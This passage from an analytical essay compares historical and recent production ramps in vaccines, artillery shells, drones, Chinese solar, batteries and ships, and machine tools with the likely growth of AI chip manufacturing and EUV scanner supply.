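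When a vaccine company uses a contractor, it hands over its process, and the contractor's staff have to reproduce it on different equipment and show that the product is the same. This technology transfer can be slow even between willing partners. Merck, a large and experienced vaccine maker, had agreed to produce Janssen's vaccine, but Merck's lines were still idle in March 2021, and Janssen expected none of its first 100 million US doses to come from them. Defense officials had negotiated the right to have other companies make most of the vaccines if the original company gave up. They doubted that using this right would always be worthwhile, because the new manufacturer would need both the facilities and the expertise.

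Materials also ran short, including single-use plastic bags for mixing and growing ingredients, and the lipids (fatty molecules) that enclose the RNA in Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines. Companies told GAO they were waiting 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that had usually shipped within a week. Filling lines were another likely bottleneck, so officials helped Catalent add a line, and Pfizer added two of its own.

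The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets federal agencies put priority ratings on contracts, as the government did during the Second World War. All six vaccine programs had these ratings, and by March 2021 most of the companies reported that shortages were not delaying production. But Janssen warned that the ratings could cause shortages of other life-saving medicines and encourage unnecessary stockpiling. Warp Speed officials also reported that makers of seasonal flu vaccine were starting to lose out on supplies. The health department replied that worldwide demand was the main cause.

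Quality control failed at Emergent BioSolutions' Baltimore plant, which made bulk vaccine for both Janssen and AstraZeneca. In early 2021, material from AstraZeneca's vaccine contaminated a batch of Janssen's, ruining enough for up to 15 million doses. Inspectors then found poor sanitation and badly trained staff, and production stopped for more than three months. Making both vaccines in one building had saved time but created the risk of mixing them. The plant was also short of experienced people. Defense Department personnel were filling quality-control jobs and stayed two months longer than planned because Emergent was still hiring.

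Even with these failures, the ramp was fast. Patients received the first authorized doses seven months after Warp Speed began, and weekly releases tripled three months later. But the science had begun much earlier. In 2013, the Pentagon's research agency awarded Moderna a grant of up to $24.6 million to develop its RNA technology.

### American shells, 2022 to 2026

One plant makes the steel body of a 155-millimeter shell, and another fills it with explosive. The US produced about 14,000 shells a month when Russia invaded Ukraine and 36,000 a month in March 2026, a 2.6-fold rise in four years, or about 1.3-fold a year. The production figures come from the Pentagon inspector general's July 2026 report, *Evaluation of the DoW's Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition*, which Breaking Defense covered in *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026).

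Growth was faster at first. Output reached 28,000 a month in the autumn of 2023 and about 40,000 a year later, then stalled. The fall to 36,000 could be real, or the Army may have counted differently in its earlier announcements. Portal Obronny's *Niemcy górą w wyścigu o amunicję* reports that Congress received an even higher figure, more than 50,000 a month, in February 2026. The inspector general's number is the safest because it comes from an outside review of the program, and Portal Obronny's *USA wydały miliardy na amunicję. Produkcja 155 mm wciąż daleko od celu* reports that the Army confirmed it again in July. The starting point is also uncertain. Euromaidan Press (2024) cites an estimate of only 9,000 a month in early 2022, which would make the total increase fourfold.

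Officials kept raising their targets before the factories had met the earlier ones. The table draws on Euromaidan Press, Defense Daily, the U.S. Army's *Strengthened Army industrial base doubles artillery production*, Inside Defense and Minadeo's *Army's 155mm production rate stalls, 100,000 per month mark delayed* (2025).

| Target announced | Shells per month | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 40,000 by 2025 | Reached in 2024 |
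| 2023 | 70,000 by 2025 | 40,000 in July 2025 |
| Late 2023 | 60,000 by summer 2024 | About 40,000 |
| Late 2023 | 100,000 by the end of 2025 | 36,000 in March 2026 |
| June 2024 | 55,000 by the end of summer 2024 | About 40,000 |
| July 2025 | 100,000 by mid-2026 | 36,000 in July 2026 |

The Army beat its first target but missed the later ones, mainly because it couldn't get enough shell bodies, which the inspector general identified as the limiting step. Breaking Defense gives the figures for each plant.

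| Plant making shell bodies | Monthly goal | Output, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mesquite, Texas (new) | 30,000 | 0 |
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | About 10,000 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Total | 101,000 | About 46,000 |

The Mesquite plant accounts for more than half of the gap. The Army awarded the contract to General Dynamics in late 2022, spent $469 million and opened the plant in 2024. To save time, General Dynamics bought already available machinery designed for the M107, an older shell. According to Military Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155-mm ammo production* (2026), Army officials knew that nobody had shown the equipment could make the newer M795 to American specifications. More than three years after the contract, the plant had not produced any acceptable parts. The Army now plans on 20,000 shell bodies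 a month from Mesquite and hopes to get another 9,000 from other suppliers by December 2028.

The old plant at Scranton had trouble upgrading its equipment. The three working plants made about 10,000 more shell bodies a month than the Army received finished shells, so bodies may not have been the only limit in March 2026. The Army was still adding capacity to fill shells. A Kansas plant that opened in April 2026 will fill 12,000 a month at full capacity, according to Chambers (2026), in *The U.S. Army and Day & Zimmermann inaugurate new artillery load, assemble*. Roaten, in *Energetics, propellants limiting factor for army munitions goals despite funding*, also reports that production of explosives and propellants took a long time to start.

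Money was a constraint at first. In November 2023 the Army's acquisition chief, Doug Bush, warned that the 100,000 goal was impossible without an emergency funding bill that included $3.1 billion for shells and shell plants (Roaten, 2023). Congress didn't pass the bill until the following April. But between the invasion and September 2025, the Army spent $4.5 billion on 155-millimeter production (Vandiver, 2026). More money in 2023 would probably have helped the older plants, but it would not have made Mesquite's machines suitable for the M795.

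In 1944, by contrast, American output of heavy artillery shells nearly quadrupled within about nine months, from a far larger base. The modern program was much smaller relative to the economy. The government did not order civilian factories to convert, and it relied on one contractor for three of the four shell-body plants. So the slow growth since 2022 is good evidence about a peacetime arms program but much weaker evidence about what a full mobilization could do today.

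### European shells

The German arms company Rheinmetall claims by far the steepest rise in Europe. Its chief executive, Armin Papperger, has said that its yearly shell output has grown from 70,000 to 1.1 million since 2022, or about twofold a year. The higher figure was probably capacity or a forecast, because in November 2026 the company cut its expansion plan from 1.5 million shells a year to about one million, according to Großwald's *Signal No. 199 · Rheinmetall’s shell plan* (2026). That target is no higher than the output Papperger had already claimed. Rheinmetall also bought the Spanish ammunition maker Expal in 2023, which gave it more capacity without adding to Europe's total.

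Rheinmetall's new plant at Unterlüß in northern Germany is better evidence. UNN's *The new Rheinmetall plant has already delivered tens of thousands of 155* reports that construction took 15 months and that the plant opened in August 2025. The company expects it to make 140,000 shells in 2026 and plans to reach the full rate of 350,000 a year in 2027. That would be 31 months after construction began at the earliest, which equals the wartime average for a new American aircraft assembly plant. Rheinmetall's project to build a similar factory in Ukraine had produced nothing after two and a half years and was facing closure, according to GAU's *Rheinmetall’s planned 155 mm factory in Ukraine faces shutdown* (2026).

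France has moved even more slowly. It made 30,000 shells in 2022, makes 60,000 a year now and plans to make 150,000 in 2029. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armement : la France veut multiplier sa production d'obus par cinq* (2026) reports that the only French company that can make the shell bodies went into receivership in October 2026. The state was therefore looking for a buyer for the company while paying to expand the plant that depends on its shell bodies.

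### Ukrainian drones

Ukraine's most numerous drones are small "first-person view" models. The pilot steers by live video and usually flies the drone, with its explosive charge, straight into the target. Early in the war, volunteers and small workshops assembled them from mostly Chinese motors, cameras, batteries and control boards sold for hobby and racing drones. A workshop needs benches, soldering irons and people who can learn the job quickly, so output can grow by adding workshops. Larger manufacturers followed once the state began placing big orders.

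In December 2023 President Zelensky set a goal of one million drones for 2024. The defense ministry later said it had bought more than 1.5 million first-person-view drones in 2024 and planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025. These figures are official announcements of purchases and plans, so they are weaker evidence than an audited count of output, and they leave out drones that volunteers paid for. But the growth was clearly much faster than for shells.

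The figures are for final assembly. Ukraine could triple assembly without the world's output of small motors or camera chips tripling, because its workshops could get parts from a large industry that already served civilian customers. Ukrainian companies have since begun to make more of the parts themselves, partly because China restricted exports, but making parts is slower than assembling them.

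### Which of these chipmaking resembles

| | Lag | Growth | Product | Source of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Covid-19 vaccines | 7 months from launch of the program to first doses | 3× in about two months | Complex, with strict quality tests | Mostly existing drug plants |
| US 155 mm shells | Over three years at Mesquite, with no usable parts | 2.6× in four years | Simple | A few old plants and some new ones |
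| Ukrainian attack drones | Probably months | 3× planned for 2025 | Simple assembly of complex parts | Foreign makers of commercial parts |

Chips are more like vaccines than like artillery shells or drones. Both are made in clean rooms through a long series of steps, microscopic contamination can ruin a batch, and a second factory needs more than the recipe to start making them. Both also depend on experienced engineers and quality-control staff, whom Emergent couldn't hire quickly even with the government paying.

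The speed of the vaccine ramp is much less likely to carry over to AI chips. Vaccine companies could adapt existing plants, and they needed very little material. A dose of Pfizer's original vaccine contains 30 micrograms of RNA, so a billion doses take 30 kilograms. Makers of leading-edge chips have no comparable pool of idle plants, and doubling the output of AI chips takes roughly twice as many processed wafers.

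Once existing capacity is full, chipmakers, much like the shell makers, need new buildings and specialized machines and then have to prove that the line works. The shell plants are therefore the better guide to how long a new fab would take, though probably an optimistic one, because forging steel is much easier than making chips. Mesquite also shows the risk of using whatever machines are available to save time.

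The drone workshops resemble the factories that assemble finished chips into AI servers. Server assembly could probably expand within months, but only as fast as the chips arrive.

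## China's state-directed growth in solar, batteries, ships and chips

The shell programs were small compared with the economies that paid for them. China has run a much larger industrial program in peacetime. For two decades its central and local governments have made it cheap to build factories in favored industries, and companies have built a great many. None of the resulting ramps matched the American aircraft ramp of 1940 to 1944, although solar panels came fairly close for three years.

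### How fast output grew

Chinese factories made about 575 gigawatts (GW) of solar modules (finished panels) in 2025, nearly six times as much as in 2019. The solar figures up to 2022 come from PVTIME's *Top 10 Chinese Module Suppliers Shipped Over 240GW Globally in 2022*. Those for 2023 and 2024 come from IEA-PVPS (2025), the International Energy Agency's solar research program, and the 2025 figure comes from TaiyangNews' *China Solar PV News Snippets*. The battery figures cover vehicle and storage batteries and come from the China Automotive Battery Innovation Alliance and Mysteel's *China's cumulative installed capacity of power batteries reaches 769.7 GWh in 2025*. The first entry in each column is calculated from the next year's output and growth rate.

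| Year | Solar modules (GW) | Annual multiplier | Batteries (GWh) | Annual multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 99 | | | |
| 2020 | 125 | 1.3 | | |
| 2021 | 182 | 1.5 | | |
| 2022 | 289 | 1.6 | 546 | |
| 2023 | 518 | 1.8 | 778 | 1.4 |
| 2024 | 627 | 1.2 | 1,097 | 1.4 |
| 2025 | 575 | 0.9 | 1,756 | 1.6 |

Other sources give lower figures. TaiyangNews' *China’s Solar PV Market To Slow Down To Around 255 GW* gives 588 GW of modules for 2024. For batteries, SMM's *Total Lithium Battery Production in China Reached 1,170 GWh in 2024* (2025) reports an official count that grew by 24% that year rather than 41%.

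Chinese yards completed ships totaling 53.7 million deadweight tons (the weight a ship can carry) in 2025. That was 11% more than in 2024 and 56% of the world total, according to Xinhua's *China's shipbuilding sector maintains global lead in 2025* (2026). The steep growth came earlier, when China went from building less than a tenth of the world's ships around 2000 to being the largest producer by 2009. In 2006 the government set a goal of 22 million tons a year by 2015, which the yards met several years early. If output was still at least that high in 2015, it grew by an average of less than 10% a year over the following decade.

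| | Best three years | Annual multiplier | Longer period | Annual multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese solar modules | 2020–23 | 1.6 | 2019–25 | 1.3 |
| Chinese batteries | 2022–25 | 1.5 | | |
| US military aircraft, number | 1940–43 | 2.4 | 1940–44 | 2.0 |
| US military aircraft, airframe weight | 1940–43 | 3.1 | 1940–44 | 2.6 |

The IEA estimates that the world's use of electric-vehicle batteries grew more than sevenfold between 2020 and 2025. That is again about 1.5 times a year, but over five years rather than three.

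American aircraft production grew faster than solar partly because it started from a small base in 1940. Between 1941 and 1944, when the industry was already large, production grew by a factor of 1.7 a year measured by number of planes and 2.3 measured by airframe weight. Both rates are still faster than solar's, but the first is only slightly faster.

AI compute is already growing faster than any of the Chinese series. If the number of AI chips grew at Chinese solar's best rate and performance per chip kept growing 1.6-fold a year, compute would grow about 2.6-fold a year, only slightly faster than the current 2.5-fold.

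Solar companies grew by adding capacity rather than by filling idle plants. Module capacity rose from 220 GW in 2020 to 920 GW in 2023, growing 1.6-fold a year, the same rate as output. The earlier stages of production kept up. In 2023, according to IEA-PVPS, output of polysilicon (the purified raw material) rose by 72%, of wafers by 80% and of cells by 79%. An AI chip ramp would also need this kind of growth at every stage of production.

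### Credit, land and guaranteed buyers

Shipbuilding is the best-documented example of how the state encouraged construction. *Industrial Policy Implementation* (Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, 2025) describes help at every step. New yards got quicker permits and coastal land far below market price. Existing yards got long-term, low-interest loans and could write off equipment faster for tax purposes, much as American aircraft makers had demanded in 1940. Government-directed banks lent to ship buyers, and state-supported steelmakers sold the yards cheap steel.

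Local governments then competed to attract the industry. Zhejiang was the first province to name shipbuilding a "pillar industry", and sixteen provinces gave it that or a similar status in their plans for 2011–15. Jiangsu set up dedicated banks for its shipyards. In other industries, cities and provinces have also often bought shares in new factories, so the companies had to raise less money themselves.

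As a result, many firms built shipyards at once. More than 30 new yards opened each year during the boom, compared with one or two a year in Japan and in South Korea. A single company has to find managers for every plant it adds, a problem that held back American airframe makers after 1940. When dozens of companies build, each has to find managers only for its own yards, although many of the companies will be bad at building ships.

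The battery industry grew more through clusters of suppliers. The battery maker CATL started in 2011 in Ningde, a coastal city in Fujian that had no producers of the main battery materials. Local authorities and leading firms then attracted such producers, according to the Fujian Provincial Government (2026), and the cluster's output passed 300 billion yuan ($43 billion) in 2025.

Solar companies could count on buyers. Projects approved in 2021 and 2022 could sell their electricity at the local benchmark price for coal power, so developers could roughly predict their earnings. The government also planned enormous solar farms in the Gobi and other deserts and ran a program to put solar panels on roofs across whole counties. It required each province to absorb a set share of renewable power, and 98% of solar output was used in 2023.

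Chinese plants also seem to be built quickly, though the evidence is patchy. TCL Solar announced in 2026 that it would convert 20 GW of cell capacity and 25 GW of module capacity to a newer design by the end of March 2027, or in about a year. A new shipyard probably took up to two years, because new openings fell to almost nothing within a couple of years after the government stopped accepting applications in 2009 but let approved projects continue. Both estimates end when a plant is ready to start production, so they aren't comparable with the 31 months that American aircraft plants needed to reach full operation.

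### What the shipbuilding subsidies achieved

Nobody has published a full account of what China paid its shipbuilders, partly because trade agreements prohibit direct subsidies. Barwick and colleagues therefore inferred the amount from the Chinese firms' balance sheets and from quarterly records of orders, deliveries and backlogs at 266 Chinese, 108 Japanese and 46 South Korean yards from 1998 to early 2014. They estimated what it should cost a yard of a given size, age and location to build ships, invest or enter the industry. They took the subsidy to be the fall in Chinese costs under the new policy that the yards' characteristics could not explain.

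The estimates went into a model of the world shipbuilding industry. In each quarter, every yard chooses how much to build, knowing that more ships will push down the price. It then decides whether to close and, if it stays open, how much to invest. Potential newcomers compare the cost of entry with the profits they expect. Running the model with and without the subsidies shows how much of the growth the subsidies caused.

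China's shipbuilding subsidies came to about 624 billion yuan ($91 billion) from 2006 to 2013. They raised investment in Chinese shipyards by 140%, the number of new yards by 120%, and China's share of the world market by more than 40%. An earlier study by Kalouptsidi used a similar method and found that the Chinese industry would have been half as large without subsidies, according to *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021).

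The method's weakness is that it would count any other unmeasured cause of lower Chinese costs after 2006 as a subsidy. But the timing supports the researchers' conclusion. Ship prices collapsed after 2008, yet Chinese investment and production kept rising while other countries' did not. It's hard to see why private owners would have expanded then without help.

The subsidies raised Chinese shipyards' lifetime profits by only 18% of what the subsidies cost. Almost 70% of the money subsidized entry, which mainly attracted small, inefficient yards that later stood idle. Subsidies for production and investment did better, bringing in 1.53 yuan of revenue for every yuan spent. Returns also depended on timing, because building extra ships during a boom, when yards are already stretched, costs much more than building the same number in a slump.

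The study also found no evidence that shipbuilding became cheaper through yards learning from the industry's growing experience. The clearest wider benefit was that a larger world fleet lowered freight rates by about 6%, which the researchers calculate added $144 billion a year to China's trade.

A government that needed ships urgently might accept an 18% return, as governments do in wartime. A more serious problem for the comparison with AI is that 70% of China's expansion came at the expense of Japanese and South Korean yards, so world output grew much less than Chinese output. A national chip program could likewise raise domestic output quickly while adding little to the world's compute, if it mostly took engineers, machines or customers from chipmakers elsewhere.

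### Idle factories and price wars

By 2024 the world's solar factories could make 1,405 GW of modules a year, 83% of it in China, according to pv magazine USA's *Thirty-five countries now operate GW-scale annual PV markets* (2025). They made 726 GW. A company that has already built a factory will keep selling as long as the price covers materials, power and wages, even if it never earns back the cost of building it. With about half the industry's capacity idle, prices fell towards that level.

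Between January and November 2024, polysilicon prices fell by more than 35% and wafer prices by more than 45%, according to PVTIME. *China deploys 277.57 GW of solar in 2024* (pv magazine, 2025) reports that revenue at companies in the core supply chain fell 29% from the year before and profit fell 72%.

The government has since campaigned against "involution", a Chinese term for competition so intense that every company ends up worse off. Prices began to recover in July 2025, according to TaiyangNews' *CPIA Revises 2025 China Solar Projections Up To 300 GW AC*, and TaiyangNews' *China’s Solar PV Manufacturing Faces Demand, Pricing Reset In 2025* credits the campaign with steadier prices and smaller losses. Producers also cut polysilicon output by 26% in 2025, the first fall since 2013, according to PVTIME's *Large-scale Commercialisation & Global Industrial Transformation of China’s PV and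 ESS Industry*. But the glut isn't over. China's module capacity shrank by less than 6% in 2025, to 1,089 GW, which was still almost twice its output. TCL Solar expected to lose at least 3.6 billion yuan in the first half of 2026.

Shipbuilding went through the same cycle earlier. After the 2009 ban on new yards, the government published a "White List" in 2014 of 60 firms that would get priority for subsidies and bank loans. Barwick and colleagues estimate that concentrating support on the lowest-cost producers would have prevented much of the waste, but the list favored state-owned yards over the most efficient ones.

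The solar ramp ended because companies couldn't sell more panels at a profit, so its growth rate doesn't show how fast output could physically have grown. Polysilicon, wafer, cell and module plants could each have supported at least 900 GW of module production in 2023. If they had all run at full stated capacity, module output would have grown by a factor of about 1.9 a year from 2020, instead of 1.6. The 1.9 figure is generous, because some of the stated capacity was probably obsolete and factories also had spare capacity in 2020.

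Chinese shipyards, by contrast, took new orders in 2025 for twice the tonnage they completed, and their order book at the end of the year was equal to about five years of work. Yet output grew by only 11%. After the last bust, owners have good reason to be careful about new yards. Many of the ships have also become harder to build. The shipbuilder Hudong-Zhonghua says that China leads by tonnage but South Korea still dominates the high-end segment (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Hudong-Zhonghua sees high-end shipbuilding as growth anchor*, 2026).

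### Advanced chips under export controls

China has financed its chipmakers through a national fund since 2014, but the money has produced the least volume in advanced chips. Export controls by the United States and its allies keep the best chipmaking equipment, including ASML's EUV scanners, out of the country, so SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, has to make Huawei's AI processors with older machines.

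Estimates of its capacity depend on which chips one counts. UDN's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, a Taiwanese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, puts advanced wafer output at about 30,000 a month in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports a plan to increase production of the two finest grades fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of 20,000. Its broader count, which includes somewhat older designs, is 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month in 2025 and 50,000 to 60,000 or more in 2026.

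Estimates of AI chips vary about as much. UDN estimates about 1.5 million from Huawei in 2026, double the 2025 number, half of them from the new Ascend 950 line. An earlier Bloomberg report, cited in MEXC News' *Huawei's aggressive AI chip target threatens Nvidia's market dominance*, said Huawei planned for up to 1.6 million dies, the individual pieces of silicon. Huawei's main processor at the time used two dies, so this could mean as few as 800,000 finished chips. The total included some dies that Huawei already had in stock.

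High-bandwidth memory is even harder to count, because Chinese producers don't publish their output. Every processor Huawei plans to make needs this memory, but some of it could be foreign stock bought before the United States restricted sales, so chip shipments don't measure China's own memory production.

The planned doubling of Huawei's chip output in 2026 would be faster growth than solar's best year, though from a small base. But China still has much less AI computing power than America. UDN cites an estimate by the research firm Bernstein that China had 14% as much in 2025. Nvidia's best chip also has about four times the computing power of Huawei's. In solar, China made 86% of the world's modules in 2024, according to IEA-PVPS.

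Weak demand can't explain the difference. Prices for Huawei's 950PR have reportedly risen by about 20%, and Tom's Hardware expects the planned 750,000 chips to fall short of what customers want. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Huawei brought the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, forward by three quarters while admitting that it couldn't meet demand. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the AI company DeepSeek, has told investors that manufacturing capacity will be the main constraint on Chinese AI chips through 2028.

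Funding expanded production faster in solar than in chips because a new solar company could buy nearly everything it needed. Chinese chipmakers can't buy EUV scanners, so they print the finest patterns in several passes on older machines. Each extra pass takes machine time and can introduce errors, so each machine processes fewer wafers and each wafer yields fewer working chips. SMIC gets substantially fewer working chips per wafer than TSMC on comparable processes.

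Dozens of newcomers also cannot enter the industry, as they did in solar and shipbuilding, because so few firms know how to make these chips. The Chinese government is trying to change this by encouraging Huawei and other chip companies to license processes to each other, as American engine makers and rubber companies did to expand output during the war.

China's official target is to go from 30,000 advanced wafers a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030. That would require growth of about 1.8 times a year for five years. Solar grew 1.6 times a year for three years, without the equipment restrictions that chipmakers face. I would treat the target as a sign of how much China is willing to spend rather than as a forecast.

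We can't infer from this how fast TSMC could expand with the same kind of support, because TSMC can buy the machines that SMIC can't. China's experience mainly shows how much the lack of one kind of machine can hold back a well-funded industry.

### Additions to the power supply

Of the sectors China has directed, electricity has produced the most that a data center could use directly. China added about 540 GW of generating capacity in 2025, calculated from the total and growth rate in pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026). This included 315 GW of solar and 119 GW of wind.

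China's annual solar additions were about the same in 2021 (54 GW) as in 2017 (53 GW), according to Bernreuter Research's *China’s solar market is more dynamic than doomsayers predict*. They then rose to 278 GW in 2024, growing by an average factor of 1.7 a year. A backlog of delayed projects contributed to the growth in 2023, when additions more than doubled.

These figures overstate the usable power, because panels produce nothing at night. Lyu, Xie and colleagues report in *National Survey Report of PV Power Applications in China 2024* that China's solar plants generated 834 terawatt-hours in 2024. That is about 13% of what they would have produced at full output all year. At that rate, the 315 GW added in 2025 will supply about 40 GW on average. That is still a lot of electricity by AI standards, and developers in the United States are struggling to find enough for their new data centers.

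Growth has stopped for now. An analyst quoted in Carbon Brief's *Chart* expects perhaps 120 GW of new solar in 2026, while the industry association forecasts 180 to 240 GW. Even 240 GW would be a fall of almost a quarter.

### How close this came to mobilization

China's program resembles the American program of 1940 more than that of 1942. Like the American government in 1940, China's took on much of the financial risk of building factories and left companies to run them. It didn't ration metal among industries or order carmakers to make solar panels. Companies decided how much to produce, and when they had built too much, prices fell and growth stopped. By contrast, the American government wanted more planes than factories could build through 1943, and it kept buying them until the war ended in 1945.

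The solar and battery multipliers are therefore good evidence of how much cheap credit and strong demand can increase production in a modern economy, and they probably underestimate what China could do with those products in an emergency. They are weaker evidence about chip production, which takes longer to learn and depends on machines that are much harder to get.

Chinese officials have come closest to wartime methods in AI chips. UDN reports that Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned large AI companies that anyone who refused to use Chinese chips was a traitor, and that regulators privately told firms to stop buying from Nvidia. This pressure guarantees Huawei customers, but Huawei already had more orders than it could fill. Analysts think China will need at least ten years to match today's EUV scanners.

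## Machine tools then and chipmaking equipment now

Chinese chipmakers can't buy EUV scanners, and TSMC can buy only as many as ASML makes. American arms manufacturers had a similar problem in 1940 with machine tools, the powered machines that cut or press metal into shape, such as lathes, grinders and forging presses. Many new factories stood partly empty until more machine tools arrived.

### Why orders for machines jump so sharply

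Suppose a factory has 100 lathes that each last 20 years, so it buys five a year. To double its output within a year by the same methods, it has to buy 105, which is 21 times its normal order. If it then stops growing, it needs only ten a year, so its orders fall by 90%. The lathe maker therefore has to expand before its customers do and by a much larger factor, and it may have little use for the new capacity afterwards.

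Customers can soften the jump by adding shifts, but only until their lathes run day and night.

Toolmakers need machine tools themselves, so a toolmaker has to build or buy machines for its own plant before it can ship more to customers.

### American machine tools, 1939 to 1942

Deliveries of American machine tools rose from $200 million in 1939 to $840 million in 1941, or about twofold a year, according to TIME's *$2,000,000,000 Worth of Tools*. Employment grew from 43,000 to 110,000, so the value delivered per worker rose about 1.6-fold. Longer hours and higher prices probably account for some of that.

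Machine tool makers at first tried to supply both arms makers and civilian customers. Early in 1941 they were still equipping car companies to build new models, and TIME expected them to produce $650 million worth of tools that year. Then Edward Stettinius, the government's priorities director, restricted deliveries from 2 March to put defense work first. Output for the year beat TIME's forecast by 29%.

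The government also placed "pool orders", in which it promised to buy standard tools before any arms maker had asked for them. Toolmakers could then start work without the risk of being left with unsold machines. Many ran their plants around the clock and offered fewer models. Arms plants often accepted simple, single-purpose machines that new workers could learn quickly.

By the time of the attack on Pearl Harbor, machine tool deliveries had reached $100 million a month. The War Production Board asked for $166 million a month in 1942, or about $2 billion over the year. Toolmakers delivered $1.54 billion, according to testimony in the Senate Select Committee on Small Business' *Machine-Tool Shortages* (1952). That was 1.8 times the 1941 figure, or less if the 1942 figure includes metal-pressing machines, which the 1941 figure left out.

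Over the three years, output nearly doubled each year on average. The committee reports a tenfold rise over the prewar average, but that average includes years of very low demand. Tool output peaked in 1942, more than a year before aircraft output, as one would expect if factories had to get their machines first.

### The Korean War shortage

Toolmakers had very little business after the war. The government sold 300,000 surplus machines at 15 cents on the dollar, TIME reported, and production slumped for five years. When the Korean War began in June 1950, the industry had only about 300 companies, which normally employed an average of 200 to 250 people each.

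| Month | Shipments | Unfilled orders, in months of output |
|---|---|---|
| July 1950 | Just over $25 million | |
| July 1951 | About $48 million | 23 |
| January 1952 | About $86 million | 17 |

Shipments nearly doubled in the first year and then grew 1.8-fold in only six months, though higher prices made up part of the growth. The shorter wait in January 1952 is also less of an improvement than it looks, because unfilled orders had grown by about a third, from $1.1 billion (23 months of output at the July rate) to about $1.5 billion (17 months at the January rate).

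Critics blamed the slow first year on toolmakers' reluctance to expand or subcontract. The toolmakers blamed Washington, and they had a good case. In January 1951 the government froze prices at recent levels. A machine tool took 6 to 12 months to build, so many companies would have had to sell at prewar prices while paying more for labor and materials. Toolmakers also had no special claim on scarce metal. One senior official reportedly said that machine tools were "no more important than pots & pans".

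In July 1951 the government changed course. It raised the price ceilings, gave toolmakers better access to metal, deferred their workers from the draft and placed pool orders worth more than $1 billion. Within about three months, according to TIME's *Troubleshooter*, the industry was well launched on a 400% expansion. The toolmakers also subcontracted parts or whole machines to 1,200 firms, which came to produce more than 20% of output. Swan Bergstrom, who gave these subcontracting figures to the Senate Select Committee on Small Business, ran part of the program and had an interest in crediting it, but the timing supports his account.

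Special-purpose tools were the hardest to supply. Jet engines and new bombers needed parts that no existing machine could make. Engineers at Cincinnati Milling, the largest American toolmaker, might be given a description of a new landing gear and have to invent a machine to produce it. Such a machine took months to design and months more to build, and the company was spending two-thirds of its effort on standard models. A finished machine could also sit idle on the factory floor because it lacked an electric starter.

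Standard tools were at least easy to reuse. Federal officials searched schools and universities, which had bought surplus machines cheaply after 1945, and had located 2,681 machines by May 1952. Only 397 of these had gone to arms makers or the military. One college, the Des Moines University of Lawsonomy, had bought 62 machines for $4,480 and resold 45 of them for more than $120,000, which suggests how scarce tools had become.

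### EUV scanners and the company that makes them

A scanner uses light to print a circuit pattern on a wafer. In an EUV scanner, a laser hits tiny droplets of molten tin, which give off extreme ultraviolet light. Glass absorbs this light, so the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses. The mirrors direct the light to a mask, which carries the pattern, and then focus a smaller image of it onto the wafer. The mask and the wafer move in opposite directions at high speed, and each new layer has to line up with the one below to within a few nanometers.

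ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes the light source in San Diego, using lasers from the German company Trumpf. Another German company, Carl Zeiss SMT, makes all the optics. An essay on longform.social quotes ASML's warning to investors that it could hardly do business if Zeiss were unable to maintain or expand production. ASML has about 5,100 suppliers, according to its *Strategic report*. After building and testing a scanner in the Netherlands, ASML takes it apart, flies it to the customer, and assembles and tests it again, which takes many months.

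ASML sold 42 standard EUV scanners in 2024 and 44 in 2025, according to ASML's *Financial performance*. It also sold six of a newer "high-NA" type, which prints finer patterns and which chipmakers have hardly begun to use in mass production. In July 2026, ASML (2026) announced capacity for about 65 standard scanners that year and 30% more in 2027, and said it was looking into another 30% for 2028. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) puts this at roughly 85 scanners in 2027 and 110 in 2028.

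The table adds these to the scanners already in use. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that chipmakers had 250 to 300 at the start of 2026. The table starts from the midpoint, 275, and assumes that none retire.

| Year | New standard scanners | Annual multiplier | In use at year's end | Growth of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 42 | | | |
| 2025 | 44 | 1.05 | 275 | |
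| 2026 (planned) | 65 | 1.48 | 340 | 1.24 |
| 2027 (planned) | 85 | 1.31 | 425 | 1.25 |
| 2028 (under study) | 110 | 1.29 | 535 | 1.26 |

The stock grows by about a quarter each year, far more slowly than sales of AI chips. RTTNews' *ASML Q3 Profit Surges, Lifts FY26 Outlook* (2026) reports that by October ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expected even this plan to fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, and that the company was looking for ways to make more machines in 2028. The expansion announced in July fits inside ASML's existing clean rooms, according to StatementDog's transcript and summary of the company's investor call, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). A large new site in Eindhoven won't finish its first phase until 2029, according to CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026).

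### Other chipmaking tools and how long they take to arrive

Scanners are one of many kinds of machine in a fab. Deposition machines lay down thin films, etching machines use reactive gases to remove the parts the pattern leaves exposed, and inspection machines look for defects. The fab repeats these steps for every layer of a wafer. Several companies make deposition and etching machines, so a chipmaker depends less on any one of them than on ASML.

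Demand for all this equipment has risen faster than TSMC expected. In late 2025, the company estimated how many machines it would need to buy to meet demand in 2026. That estimate had risen to 1.5 times its original level within a quarter and to 1.9 times by July, deputy co-chief operating officer Cliff Hou said at an industry conference in September 2026, according to udn's *SEMICON／侯永清：AI需求劇增30年首見 台積電所需採購設備超預期* (2026).

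The 1.9 is the ratio of two forecasts for the same year. It doesn't mean that TSMC received, or even ordered, 1.9 times as many machines as in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC fab equipment demand nearly doubles in six months* (2026) reports that TSMC raised its planned capital spending for 2026 by only about 15% over the same months. The extra machines may be cheaper types, or TSMC may expect to pay for many of them later.

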